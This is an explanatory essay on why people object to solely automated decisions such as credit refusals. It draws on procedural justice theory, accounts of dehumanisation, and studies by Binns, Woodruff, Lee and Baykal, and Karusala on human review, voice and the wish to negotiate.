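# The lack of human touch in automated decisions: dehumanisation, negotiation and the demand for human review

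## Automated decisions and why people care about procedure

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes using either fixed rules or a model trained on past cases. Banks use such systems to approve loans, insurers to set premiums, employers to sort job applications and public agencies to calculate benefits. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite surveys in which the share of United States organisations using AI for personnel tasks rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. People subject to automated decisions often call them cold or impersonal and complain that there was nobody to talk to. Similar complaints about judges, managers and officials are much older, and psychologists have studied them since the 1970s.

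### A credit card refusal in Berlin

The computer system of the German bank Deutsche Kreditbank rejected a customer's credit card application. The customer had a good credit history and a high income, according to the data protection fines database Enforcement Tracker. When the customer asked for the reasons, the bank gave general information about scoring but would not explain this particular refusal. In May 2023 the Berlin data protection commissioner announced a €300,000 fine in a press release titled *Computer sagt Nein*, "Computer says no" (BlnBDI, 2023). The commissioner fined the bank for failing to explain its decision, not for using an algorithm or getting the answer wrong.

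The law firm Clyde & Co describes another case in *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine* (2025). A financial company in Hamburg used algorithms that turned down creditworthy card applicants, again without human oversight.

The Berlin customer was the decision subject, meaning the person the decision was about. The decision was "solely" automated, because no person had a real part in it. (How large that part must be before a decision stops counting as solely automated is a question on which laws differ.) A bank that wanted to bring a person in could do so at several points:

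- It could offer an opt-out, a choice, before any decision, to have a person assess the application instead of the system.
- It could put a human in the loop, so that an employee makes the decision, approves it or can change it before it takes effect.
- It could allow an appeal, a request from the customer, after the decision, to have it reconsidered.

An appeal may go to another machine. Human review is narrower: a person re-examines the automated decision and has the power to change it.

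A system with a human in the loop may also involve less human review than the phrase suggests. Wang and colleagues distinguish systems that advise a human decision-maker from systems that screen applicants first and leave a human to choose among those who pass. An employer using the second kind can truthfully say that people make its hiring decisions, even though no person reads the applications that the system screens out.

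The purpose of human review also matters. A reviewer might look for mistakes in the data, or might give the case individualised consideration, attending to its particulars instead of scoring it on general criteria. Or the customer may hope for negotiability, the chance to ask the bank to go beyond its criteria, for example because of hardship, even though the decision contains no error.

### Four kinds of fairness

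Liking a decision is different from finding it fair. In *Organizational Justice*, a review of research on fairness at work, Jason Colquitt points to hundreds of studies in which people's judgements of fairness differed from their satisfaction with the result. Researchers usually divide those judgements into four kinds. The example questions below are slightly reworded from a survey scale Colquitt published in 2001.

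| Kind of justice | What the person judges | Example question | Applied to the Berlin refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive | The outcome | Is your outcome justified, given your performance? | Did someone with this income and credit history deserve a refusal? |
| Procedural | The process that led to the outcome | Have those procedures been based on accurate information? | Did the system use correct data, and the right data? |
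| Informational | The explanation | Has he or she explained the procedures thoroughly? | Did the bank give reasons that fitted the case? |
| Interactional | The personal treatment | Has he or she treated you with respect? | Did the bank deal with the customer as someone who mattered? |

The meaning of "interactional" has narrowed slightly since Robert Bies and Joseph Moag introduced the term in 1986, when it covered both manners and explanations. Later scales put explanations in a separate category, leaving dignity and respect. The table uses this narrower sense.

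The last two questions contain a "he or she", which assumes that a person made the decision. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran into this assumption when they adapted Colquitt's questions to decisions by computer. "Have you been able to express your views and feelings during those procedures?" was one of the questions that caused trouble in their preliminary tests. Participants found it hard to interpret, partly because the scenarios were hypothetical and partly because the question seemed too human-specific for an exchange with a computer. Binns and colleagues count it as a question about interactional justice, while Colquitt's scale counts it as procedural. Both classifications are defensible, since a hearing is a step in a process and also a way of treating someone.

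Three of the seven questions on Colquitt's procedural scale concern expressing one's views, influencing the outcome and appealing against it. A lender that gives applicants no way to do any of these will therefore score badly on those questions, however accurate its model is. When people in an experiment rate algorithms as "procedurally unfair", they may doubt the calculation, or they may have noticed that they had no say in the decision.

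The four kinds also overlap. *Justice at the millennium* (2001), a meta-analysis of 183 studies, found that they were moderately to highly related, though each explained something about overall fairness judgements that the others did not. For example, Binns and colleagues write that a thorough explanation helps people judge whether the process was fair, and that people who think it was fair are more willing to accept the outcome as fair. So a customer who describes a bank as cold may be reacting partly to a missing explanation.

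Applicants who are refused a card also care about how the decision was made, partly because people use judgements about the outcome and the procedure for different purposes. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) report in *An integrative framework*, a review of how outcomes and procedures combine, that the fairness of the outcome matters more to people's satisfaction with the result, whereas the fairness of the procedure matters more to their opinion of the institution.

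### Two explanations of voice

Voice is the chance to state one's case to the decision-maker, whether or not it changes the outcome. People generally rate a procedure as fairer when it gives them voice. Researchers have long argued about why.

The older explanation comes from John Thibaut, a social psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, whose book *Procedural Justice* (1975) drew on experiments with simulated legal disputes. They distinguished decision control, the power to settle the dispute, from process control, the power to select and present the evidence on which somebody else will settle it. People who take a dispute to a judge give up decision control, but they try to keep process control, because a judge who has heard their evidence is more likely to reach a result they can accept. On this instrumental account, people value voice because it lets them influence the outcome.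 The Berlin customer would want a hearing so that somebody would look again at the income and the credit history. The customer would have no reason to want one if the bank's system never erred and no employee had any discretion to depart from it.

The social psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler gave a different explanation in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). People want to know where they stand in the groups they belong to, such as a workplace or a country. They are seldom told directly, so they infer it from how people in authority treat them. An official who hears someone out shows that the person's views deserve attention. In a 1992 paper, Tyler and Lind named three things that people look for in an authority: neutrality, good intentions and recognition of their own standing. Influence over the outcome is not among them, so on this relational account voice can be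 worth having even when it does not change the decision.

Wang and colleagues explain how the two accounts differ on errors. If people value a procedure because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more when mistakes are common, but the error rate should matter little if they value it as a sign of their standing. Researchers have trouble telling these motives apart because an ordinary hearing gives people both influence and respect, and a high fairness rating could come from either.

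Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley separated them by varying when people could speak. In their experiment, reported in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), an experimenter set 179 undergraduates a goal for a work task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and the rest not at all. The researchers also gave the students relevant information about the task, irrelevant information or none, which made nine combinations in all. The students then judged how fair the procedure had been.

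People who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings, followed by those who spoke after it and then those who never spoke. Relevant information also raised the ratings.

The students who spoke before the goal was set had both a hearing and a chance to change the goal, so comparing them with the silent students cannot show which of the two made the procedure seem fairer. Those who spoke afterwards had only a hearing, yet they still rated the procedure as fairer than the silent students did. An instrumentalist could reply that some of them perhaps hoped the experimenter would relent. Lind, Kanfer and Earley had asked the students how much control they felt they had, and this feeling accounted for some of the effect of voice but not all of it. The students who spoke before the goal was set gave higher fairness ratings than those who spoke afterwards, which fits the instrumental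 view that influence also matters.

Later work has mostly kept both explanations. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) treats it as established that voice works in both ways and uses two laboratory studies to examine when each applies. People's motivation to speak depended partly on the authority who would hear the grievance. In the two studies of *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003), participants assessed their own written work after being promised different amounts of influence over the final evaluation. Those who placed more value on the chance to speak also judged the procedure fairer. Because this is a correlation between two self-reports, it is weaker evidence than the random assignment used in 1990.

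These findings may not fully apply to a refused loan. The students of 1990 had little at stake, and someone who needs the money may care much more about influence. The students also had a human experimenter listening to them. In a 1987 study, Tyler found that voice without influence made a procedure seem fairer only when people believed that the authority had considered what they said. Robert Folger, who brought the word "voice" into this research, and his colleagues described a "frustration effect", in which people are more resentful after a hearing they believe is a sham than after no hearing. An online form with a comments box gives an applicant voice, in the relational sense, only if the applicant believes that someone or something will take the comments into account.

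A third explanation is that people object to unfair treatment because they think it is wrong, whether or not it harms them. Cropanzano and colleagues (2001), in a review of why employees care about justice, call this the "moral virtues" model and set it beside the instrumental and relational models. It could explain why someone with no application pending may still dislike the thought of a machine refusing another person's.

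### Dehumanisation

Some people who object to automated decisions call them dehumanising, a stronger word than "unfair". The most useful account of the word here comes from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who reviewed its use in fields from the study of genocide to the criticism of modern medicine in *Dehumanization* (2006). He noticed that most writers on the subject had never defined the "humanness" that victims were supposedly denied, and he proposed that there are two kinds.

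The first consists of traits that people think unique to humans, such as refinement, self-control, moral sense and higher thought. The second, which Haslam calls human nature, consists of traits that people think typical of humans, even if other animals share them, such as emotion, warmth, curiosity and a will of one's own. When he and his colleagues asked participants to rate personality traits on both scales, the ratings were either unrelated or negatively related, so people seem to hold two separate ideas of what makes someone human. Denying someone the first kind of trait likens them to an animal. Haslam uses the term mechanistic dehumanisation for denying them the second, which likens them to an object or a robot.

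Haslam lists the qualities that a person seems to have under the mechanistic form: inertness, coldness, rigidity, fungibility (being interchangeable with others) and lack of agency. Disgust and contempt accompany the animalistic form, while the mechanistic form is marked by indifference and needs no hostility. Haslam gives technology and medicine as its typical settings. In his summary, critics of modern medicine complain that it standardises treatment at the expense of the patient's individuality, relies on measurements more than on what patients say about their own experience, and leaves patients nothing to do but submit. Most of these complaints could also be made about how credit scoring treats applicants.

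Fungibility is perhaps the closest fit. A model that predicts repayment from the records of past borrowers will give the same score to any two applicants whose recorded details match, whatever else is true of them, and so will a clerk with a printed table of points. Haslam's examples include standardised tests in schools, which teachers and examiners have long run without algorithms. People can therefore subject one another to mechanistic dehumanisation, and putting a person back into the process does not automatically end it.

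Haslam's account describes how one person perceives another, so it needs adjusting for automated decisions, because a scoring system does not perceive the applicant at all. Researchers can still study the experience of the person being judged. Haslam and Brock Bastian examined the experience of being dehumanised in a 2011 paper on everyday dehumanisation. They associated mechanistic treatment with sadness, anger and a kind of mental numbness, and animalistic treatment with shame and guilt. In automated decisions, then, dehumanisation means treating people as objects or data points, or making them feel treated that way.

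The "or" in that definition matters because feeling dehumanised and being wronged do not always occur together. The bank wronged the Berlin customer by withholding an explanation the law required, and this would be true even if the customer had not minded and had applied elsewhere. Another applicant might get an accurate, lawful and well-explained refusal and still feel like a number. Whether that applicant has also been wronged is a moral question that researchers cannot settle with a rating scale.

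Experiments on fairness measure whether people feel fairly treated. Brockner and Wiesenfeld say in a footnote that they are concerned with perceptions of justice, not with any objective definition of it. Perceptions are worth measuring, but an organisation can improve them without improving anything else. Binns and colleagues worry about explanations that make a decision seem more just by playing on cognitive biases. The same worry applies to human review, because a reviewer who listens courteously to every applicant and then confirms every refusal might be rated highly for respect, even though applicants with errors in their files would still be refused a credit card.

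## The Oxford study of 2018: decisions called impersonal

Binns and colleagues, most of them computer scientists at Oxford, wanted to know how companies should explain automated decisions. European data protection law was about to require "meaningful information about the logic" of such decisions, and machine-learning researchers had proposed several ways of providing it. The team tested four of these on members of the public. They had not set out to study whether people miss a human decision-maker, but some participants complained that the decisions were impersonal while discussing the explanations.

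The researchers recruited 19 people in a small British city through social media and paper flyers in places such as cafés, churches and libraries. Each participant read 15 short fictional cases on a computer, three in each of five settings: a loan application, a promotion at work, a car insurance premium, an overbooked flight and a bank account frozen on suspicion of money laundering. Every case ended badly for the person in it, because earlier research had found that people care more about procedure when the outcome is bad. Participants said what they were thinking as they rated each decision. Three researchers then sorted the transcripts into themes.

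### Sarah's car insurance

In one case, an insurer sets its prices with a computer model that predicts how likely each driver is to have an accident. The model uses data from a sensor in the customer's car and from thousands of other drivers. Sarah is 35 and has been driving for 17 years. She has had one accident, which was not her fault. She drives about 800 miles a month, a fifth of it at night, and breaks the speed limit about once every two months. The system does not give her the cheapest premium.

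One version of the explanation told Sarah about Claire, an earlier customer. Claire was 38, had 18 years' experience, drove 850 miles a month, made a quarter of her trips at night and occasionally broke the speed limit. She had an accident the following year. Binns and colleagues call this a case-based explanation. They also tested three other styles:

- An input influence explanation lists how much each fact counted for or against the person.
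- A sensitivity explanation gives the amount by which each fact would have to change to reverse the decision.
- A demographic explanation gives the results for people of the same age, gender, income or occupation.

Some cases came with no explanation. Participants then rated how far they agreed with five statements: that they agreed with the decision, that they understood the process, that the factors were appropriate, that the process was fair, and that Sarah deserved the outcome.

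### The missing human touch

Many participants reacted first to the fact that a computer had made the decision. Binns and colleagues put these reactions under the heading "the (lack of) human touch". One participant who read about an employee rejected for promotion by a system said sarcastically that this would make you feel like a valued employee, and called a machine's decision based on data points "impersonal". Another said "there's no sense of negotiation". A third regretted the lack of any opportunity for "human interaction".

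These remarks may express different wishes. The sarcastic comment is about the employee's standing, since an employer who leaves a promotion to a machine seems to care little about the employee. It fits Lind and Tyler's relational account of why people value a hearing. The remark about negotiation fits the instrumental account better, since people usually negotiate to get a different result. The wish for human interaction could fit either account. The published quotations are too short to show which wish was stronger or whether participants distinguished between them.

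One participant called the system "rude" and a decision "mean". Binns and colleagues read this as an attempt to humanise the computer, and suggested that interactional justice might matter even when no human delivers the decision. But the very precise figures in the explanation also puzzled her, and led her to think the cut-off was arbitrary. A good reason for the cut-off might have satisfied her without any human contact.

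The remark in the paper's title, about reducing a human being to a percentage, belongs to another theme, objections to statistical inference. The participant who made it complained that the system had ignored a man's actual ability and success. Another objected to comparing a man with other people because "he isn't the same person". These objections would apply equally to a human clerk who used a table of statistics. Judging people on their own records might answer these objections, and some participants were more comfortable with that. One agreed with refusing a loan to an applicant with existing debts, on the grounds that the applicant had already failed to repay.

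Other participants thought the system lacked important information. One wanted the bank to consider a credit score. Another pointed out that nobody knew why an earlier borrower had defaulted, and that he might have become terminally ill. The participant who had complained about the lack of negotiation also said the company could ask more questions, "or just make the algorithm more complicated". A better model could have met one of this participant's complaints, but the applicant would still have had nobody to negotiate with.

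In practice the complaints overlap, because people often supply missing information in conversation. An applicant who asks to speak to a person may want respect, or may only want the bank to know about an illness. Binns and colleagues did not ask participants to choose between these reasons.

Participants did not object to every automated refusal. One approved of a loan refusal because its explanation showed the applicant what would have changed the result, such as asking for a smaller loan. Another found it hard to call a computer unfair when it only followed people's instructions. The participant who had mentioned negotiation described one decision as "cold" and "not fair at all really", but understandable from the business's perspective.

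### What the online studies measured

Binns and colleagues then ran two online studies to test whether the style of explanation changed people's ratings. They left out the overbooked flights, which almost everyone in the laboratory had judged very unfair.

The first study had 325 participants in five groups of 65. Each group read 12 cases, either with the same style of explanation throughout or with none. The style made little difference, except to ratings of whether the loan process was fair and whether the factors were appropriate.

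In the second study, 65 participants read about applicants whom four lenders or insurers had turned down, each explaining its decision in a different style. This time the style affected ratings of the process and the factors, and in the loan cases it also affected whether people thought the applicant deserved the outcome. Case-based explanations did worst, especially compared with sensitivity explanations. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who see the same style repeatedly get used to it and pay more attention to the facts of the case.

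The low ratings for case-based explanations fit the interviews, in which participants disliked judging one person by what another had done. But sensitivity explanations also have a practical advantage, because they tell people what to change, so the ratings do not isolate the dislike of comparison. Nor do they give a bank much reason to think that choosing a different style will make a refusal seem fairer, since most customers will see only one. (Reading 12 fictional cases is admittedly different from receiving one real refusal.)

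Neither online study measured the complaint that automated decisions lack a human touch. The researchers had dropped the questions about interactional justice that caused trouble in preliminary tests, including the one about expressing one's views. None of the five statements they kept was about respect or having a say, so a participant who thought Sarah's insurer had treated her like an object could only have marked the process as unfair, as would a participant who distrusted the model.

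The theme therefore rests only on the 19 interviews, not on the responses of the 390 online participants. Binns and colleagues report that "many" of the 19 had such reactions, without giving a number. Every case involved a computer, so the study cannot show whether participants would have found a form letter from a human clerk just as impersonal. The participants were also reacting to other people's refusals. As the researchers acknowledge, the decisions had no consequences for the participants, who could not request human review or an appeal.

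### How common is the complaint?

Some people prefer a decision without a human touch. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021) describes a pilot study in which 58 participants read about a computer system that had refused people home loans, and answered open questions as well as rating scales. Many approved of the system because they thought it was less biased than a person and treated everyone alike, going by facts and not by whether the applicant was likeable. Others said that the decisions were "missing humanity in them". One thought that some bias and personal opinion were necessary to keep decisions ethical. A few disliked the "cold approach" but welcomed the removal of personal bias.

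People on both sides were often reacting to the same feature. A system that applies the same rules to everybody ignores both an applicant's charm and any hardship its data do not record. Whether someone calls this impartial or inhuman may depend on which of the two they have in mind.

Schoeffer and colleagues do not say how many participants held each view, so the pilot shows that some participants approved but not that approval was more common than disapproval. The sample was also unusual. Participants were 25 years old on average, about half were students, and only 31% had ever applied for a loan. Those who knew more about AI tended to rate the procedure as fairer, so a young online sample may well be more favourable than the general public.

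*Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment by the American research organisation RAND. The researchers gave 5,000 people in the United States two stories. In one, an employer turned down a well-qualified job applicant after assessing a résumé and a video interview. In the other, a state agency wrongly flagged an eligible person's claim for unemployment benefit as possible fraud and denied it. For each story, the researchers randomly assigned respondents either a version with an AI algorithm or an almost identical version with human recruiters or officials.

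| Share of respondents who thought that the process... | Hiring, AI | Hiring, human | Benefits, AI | Benefits, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was unfair | 65.3% | 23.4% | 70% | 41.5% |
| might miss the best candidates, or make too many errors | 79.8% | 59.8% | 72.4% | 56.1% |
| was not transparent | 60% | 50.9% | 60.2% | 45.8% |
| might be biased against certain groups | 55.3% | 52.5% | 47.1% | 44.1% |

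Respondents were far more likely to call the process unfair when an algorithm had made the decision. The benefits figure for the algorithm is somewhat inflated, because people who had already read about a hiring algorithm judged the second algorithm more harshly. But even among those who had first read about human recruiters, 65% called the algorithm's benefits process unfair.

Treyger and colleagues link the difference mainly to worries about accuracy and transparency. Yet about 60% of those who read about human recruiters thought the recruiters might miss the best candidates, and only 23.4% called their process unfair. So respondents seem to have forgiven possible mistakes more readily when people made them than when machines did. A wish for human contact could be part of the reason, but the follow-up questions covered only accuracy, transparency and bias. The experiment is strong evidence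 that many Americans object to algorithms making these decisions, but it provides little evidence about whether they object because nobody listened to the applicant.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, summarises an earlier American survey, conducted by the Pew Research Center in 2018. In it, 57% of respondents found automated résumé screening unacceptable, and 67% said the same of automated analysis of job interviews. Their reasons included the removal of the human element, as well as privacy, unfairness and the difficulty of capturing a person's complexity in a computer system.

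The Oxford interviews, the 2021 pilot and the Pew survey all predate ChatGPT, and few participants would have had a long conversation with a computer. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a nationally representative survey of 3,513 UK residents, conducted with the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024. By then 40% of the public had used a large language model such as ChatGPT, yet 63% were uncomfortable with AI systems making decisions that affected their lives.

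Respondents also chose their concerns about particular uses of AI from prepared lists. For systems that assess whether someone will repay a loan, the most common concern was that the system would not account for individual differences (59%), followed by relying too much on technology instead of professional judgement (57%) and a lack of transparency (54%). The figures for systems that assess eligibility for welfare benefits were almost the same. Loss of human interaction was among the top three concerns only for robotic care assistants (82%) and mental health chatbots (68%).

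The lists differed between technologies, so these rankings do not directly test what people mind most. They do suggest that, for loans and benefits, a majority worry about individualised consideration. The worry about professional judgement also involves a human being, but that person thinks about the case and need not meet the applicant. Most respondents probably knew little about the systems they were judging, since only 24% had heard of AI for assessing loan repayment and 18% for assessing welfare eligibility.

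Attitudes also varied with politics. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, analysed the same survey by subtracting each person's level of concern from the benefit they saw, giving a score from −3 to +3. For welfare decisions, the most left-wing third of respondents averaged −0.6 and the most right-wing third +0.2. For loans, the averages were −0.1 and +0.4. The relationship was fairly weak, but it remained after the researchers allowed for income, education and other characteristics.

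When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, 65% chose procedures for appealing against its decisions. In a separate question about accuracy and explanations, 37% said humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them. Many people would apparently accept an automated decision more readily if they could challenge it, but the 65% figure does not show whether they wanted to appeal to a person or to another machine.

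## The four-country workshops of 2019: the wish to negotiate

One participant in the Oxford interviews felt the lack of any "sense of negotiation". Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues heard similar complaints in four countries, and in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) they proposed the term "negotiability" for what people felt they would lose. Most of the team worked for Google or the market research company Ipsos.

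In November and December 2019 the team held five three-hour workshops of 12 people each, two in Germany and one each in Finland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Professional recruiters looked for a spread of ages, incomes, education and experience of AI. After an hour's introduction to AI, the participants split into groups of six, and each group discussed two fictional organisations that were considering automating a decision. The four scenarios covered stroke diagnosis in hospitals, the screening of job applications, credit scoring and facial recognition by the police. In each, participants had to choose between three systems, and the most accurate was always the least open.

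| System | Accuracy | Stroke diagnosis | Facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 75% | Full explanation | Human review on request before any formal decision, and monthly reports to outside overseers |
| Conventional machine learning | 85% | Partial explanation | Human review on request, but no regular outside oversight |
| Deep learning, which finds its own patterns in data | 95% | No explanation | Neither |

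The job and credit scenarios also included a trade-off between accuracy and explanation. The researchers exaggerated some of these trade-offs to get people talking. Because the voting procedure changed between workshops, they do not report the votes. The study therefore shows what kinds of reasons people gave, but not how many people gave them.

Preferences depended heavily on the scenario. For strokes, participants often wanted speed and accuracy, and one Finn remarked that a good explanation is little consolation to someone "already in a casket". For credit and policing, several wanted some way to respond to the decision. One American preferred the police system that was right only 75% of the time, reasoning that nobody would trust it enough to use it as evidence.

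### Four things a borrower might ask for

Woodruff and colleagues use the term "negotiability" for cases where a decision is correct and based on accurate data, but the person affected wants the decision-maker to consider something the criteria leave out, such as extenuating circumstances or a personal relationship.

An American participant gave the example of a child who falls out of a tree, leaving the parent with medical bills and less able to pay for everything else. Suppose this parent misses a loan payment that month, and a year later a bank's system refuses them a new loan because of it. The parent could ask the bank for four different things.

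| Request | What the parent tells the bank | What the parent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting data | The payment arrived on time and the record is wrong. | A bank statement |
| Contesting an error | The payment was late, but the bank's own rules ignore a single late payment. | A copy of the rules |
| Learning how to qualify | The refusal was correct, and the parent wants to know how to get the loan next time. | An explanation, such as "make 12 payments on time" |
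| Negotiating | The record and the rules are both right, but the child was in hospital. | Someone with authority to depart from the rules |

A person who corrects their record, contests an error or learns how to qualify is working within the bank's existing criteria. A system with perfect data and clear explanations could meet all three needs, but the parent whose child was in hospital would still have nobody to ask for an exception.

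The parent could be making either of two arguments. The first is that such an accident is unlikely to happen again, so the missed payment is weak evidence of whether the parent will repay. This is a complaint that the bank's criteria are too crude, and a model that took medical emergencies into account might resolve it. The second is that a decent lender would be lenient even if the parent were a poor risk. More data would not resolve this complaint, because leniency would mean accepting a likely loss.

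People in the workshops wanted both, along with chances to offer something in return. A British participant imagined telling an employer that they lacked some required skills but learned fast, and suggesting a month's trial. Another, who worked in social housing, was happy for a chatbot to tell tenants how to pay their rent but thought a tenant who begins "I can't pay my rent because..." should always reach a human.

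### A second clerk, a second answer

The participants agreed that machines were more consistent than human decision-makers, but some did not see this as an advantage, though people usually consider inconsistency a fault. Two Americans discussed ringing their credit card companies, and one said that calls at 11 o'clock and at one could produce "two different answers" and "two different temperaments".

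Calling more than once can improve the parent's chances. Suppose each clerk approves 30% of requests like the parent's and decides independently. One call then has a 30% chance of success, and three calls have a chance of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. An automated system that refuses applicants with these details will refuse them every time. A German participant pointed out that if every employer used the same system, it would not matter whether he sent a hundred applications or a thousand.

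Participants did not like luck for its own sake. Another German participant disapprovingly compared the risk of being among the 5% whom the most accurate system got wrong to playing poker. The chance to try again seems to be what matters, and Woodruff and colleagues list it among the most influential factors in people's preferences. A patient or a defendant may get only one meaningful decision, whereas a borrower can apply elsewhere.

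This defence of human decisions has a weakness, though, because ringing again helps people with an invented emergency just as much as people with a good case. It also helps only those who have the time to ring three times and who realise that the first answer was not final.

### When nobody wanted a human

Participants often thought that straightforward decisions needed neither an explanation nor human review. An American said that a driver caught on camera running a red light should simply get a ticket, because the facts are beyond dispute. A German said much the same about a parking fine, provided the photograph was completely accurate, and another would let a machine judge whether a player was over the line.

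The facts in these examples are clear, but the speakers also accepted the criteria. A driver who ran the light while taking an injured child to hospital would not dispute the photograph, but might well want to talk to somebody about the fine. An organisation that removes humans from its "simple" cases may therefore find that some are more complicated, because a decision can look mechanical until someone has an excuse.

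These findings come from 60 people discussing situations that most of them did not regard as common in their own lives. Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge that their introduction probably influenced some of the qualities discussed. Participants also assumed that a machine could not negotiate, which Woodruff and colleagues thought future systems might disprove. Machines that converse have since made the question of whether machines can negotiate more practical. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025), for example, describes efforts to train language models to depart from a policy when people would, using requests with increasingly strong reasons.

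### A test with real chores

In the spring of 2016, more than three years before the workshops, Lee and Baykal ran an experiment that let people bargain. As they report in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions* (2017), they brought 103 people to a kitchen laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University in 33 small groups. Each group was told to imagine cleaning up before a party and had to divide real chores, including washing dishes, mopping the floor, sorting rubbish and making tea and coffee. In 17 groups (53 people), the members had up to ten minutes to agree who would do what. The other 16 groups (50 people) left the division to Spliddit, a free website that uses algorithms from economics.

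Spliddit asked each person privately to compare the chores, for instance by stating how many times they would wash the dishes to avoid mopping once. It then divided the chores so that, going by each person's own answers, all the shares were equally burdensome and nobody could get a better share without somebody else getting a worse one. The division was therefore fair by the economists' definition.

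Participants preferred the divisions they had worked out themselves. Those who had talked it over rated the fairness of their own share at 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.76 for those who had used the algorithm. They also rated the division as fairer to the group as a whole, at 6 on average compared with about 4. The ratings did not change after participants had done the work.

The interviews suggest some reasons. Fourteen of the 53 people in the discussion groups had made compromises for the others. People also often said that the other members must be content, since they had volunteered. One person admitted getting "the short end of the stick" but blamed nobody, having chosen the task freely. The groups could also settle on their own idea of fairness. Some gave everybody one long job and one short one, while others gave each job to whoever was quickest at it.

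This is good evidence that people can prefer a bargain to a mathematically fair division, but the situation was very different from that of the parent and the bank. The group members were equals, no institution had set criteria for them, and nobody was asking for an exception. Discussion also gave them a hearing, knowledge of what the others wanted, and a share in the final decision, which Thibaut and Walker called decision control. We cannot tell from the ratings which of these made the difference. In a follow-up, *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) examined control more directly by letting people change the algorithm's division.

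Not everyone enjoys bargaining. Before the chores experiment, Lee and Baykal asked 55 other people to use Spliddit to divide rent, chores, snacks or the credit for winning a game. Fourteen liked having it as a go-between for uncomfortable conversations. One said that nobody wants to tell a colleague to their face that they did less of the work. Nine thought the algorithm was fairer than people because it was objective.

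Lee and Baykal also asked participants in the chores experiment whether they tended to lead discussions and how much influence they had in groups. Those with little influence thought that discussion and the algorithm were about equally fair to the group, whereas those with a lot of influence thought discussion was clearly fairer. One participant who had taken charge at the start recalled being able to get "my pick of tasks". The statistical result was borderline, and influential people did not show the same pattern when rating their own shares. Lee and Baykal suggest that this was because some of them had volunteered for the unpleasant jobs.

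### Who gets an exception?

An American in the workshops described a bank manager in the Old West who tells a customer that he trusts him, knows his family and will give him a loan. "That's the human element," the participant said. A customer whose family the manager did not know or like would presumably have been less likely to get the loan. Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Organisations introduced rules and automation partly to reduce such inconsistency and the bias that comes with it.

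*Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024), a study led by researchers at Harvard, gives some idea of who succeeds with human officials. The researchers spoke to 44 people about housing assistance, 29 near Chennai in India and 15 in the Boston area, including applicants, officials, lawyers and case managers. The Indian applicants came from the Irula, a historically marginalised tribal community, and wanted free deeds to land on which to build houses. The American applicants were trying to get or keep public housing and rent vouchers. In both places, humans decided who received assistance, without algorithms.

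According to Michigan Legal Help's *Appealing Your Denied Application for a Housing Subsidy*, a notice refusing an American applicant public housing or a voucher must state the right to an informal hearing or review, and the applicant can get copies of the file and the rules. But Karusala and colleagues found that success often depended on knowing how to talk to the official. One lawyer said that housing agencies are not supposed to demand "magic language", yet applicants who did not use terms such as "reasonable accommodation" (a change that the law requires for a disabled person) might not get help. Another said that tenants who face losing their housing often just apologise and promise that it will not happen again, whereas a lawyer for the same tenant would give the hearing officer a reason to relent, such as that the tenant was in treatment for anxiety and depression and the doctor would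 review the medication.

Lawyers and case managers also coached people to answer briefly and avoid outbursts. A hearing officer said she decided on legal grounds, not on how people came across, though she agreed that representation helped to keep a hearing on track. A case manager said the housing authority became "kind of flexible" about deadlines once a lawyer wrote to explain that a client did not speak the language.

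Some people never ask for a decision to be reconsidered. A woman who had come to the United States from El Salvador was refused priority for housing and did not want to appeal, because she did not like to "stir up trouble". Her case manager helped her to appeal anyway, and she won. She said she would not appeal again because she did not want to bother anybody. Other programmes have the same problem earlier, when people first have to apply for help. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (2024) explains that officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, considered requests for help with rent in the order they arrived, so tenants had to know whom to contact and be able to document their eligibility. Many had already lost their homes by the time officials reached their requests.

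Near Chennai, the officials' own interests worked against applicants. Applicants reported demands for bribes. Residents of one village said that the leader of the local council had put them last for government housing because they had not supported him in an election. A lawyer who worked with the Irula said that most such leaders came from dominant castes and did not want tribal families to settle permanently, because the leaders needed the families' labour. Giving these leaders more discretion would hardly have helped the families.

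Most people in this study were contesting a refusal or chasing a neglected application, and few were asking for an exception in the strict sense. If anything, this makes the evidence more worrying for supporters of negotiation, because someone who struggles to enforce a right will probably find it even harder to obtain a favour, with no rule to cite. However, the researchers found many participants through lawyers, case managers and a charity, so they may have met an unusual number of people for whom such help was decisive.

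One episode was a true negotiation. A woman near Chennai wanted the card that entitles widows to benefits. Her husband had disappeared and she had no death certificate, so the district collector, a senior official, correctly applied the rule and repeatedly refused her. She and others in the same position then went to his office together and demanded the cards. The press took notice, and he issued them at once. The outcome seems just, but it took a protest, and the researchers could not tell whether later applicants in the same position would benefit.

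### When the official cannot bend

Negotiation also requires an official who is free to say yes. One woman in the Boston area was losing her housing voucher and eventually understood that she had no legal defence. No bargain was available at her hearing, but she still wished somebody had been beside her, because she would at least have left with "my dignity and my self worth". Her wish fits the relational account of voice better than the instrumental one. But she wanted an ally, and the official across the table did not provide one. Folger's "frustration effect" suggests that a hearing can even make matters worse if people believe that the decision-maker does not intend to listen.

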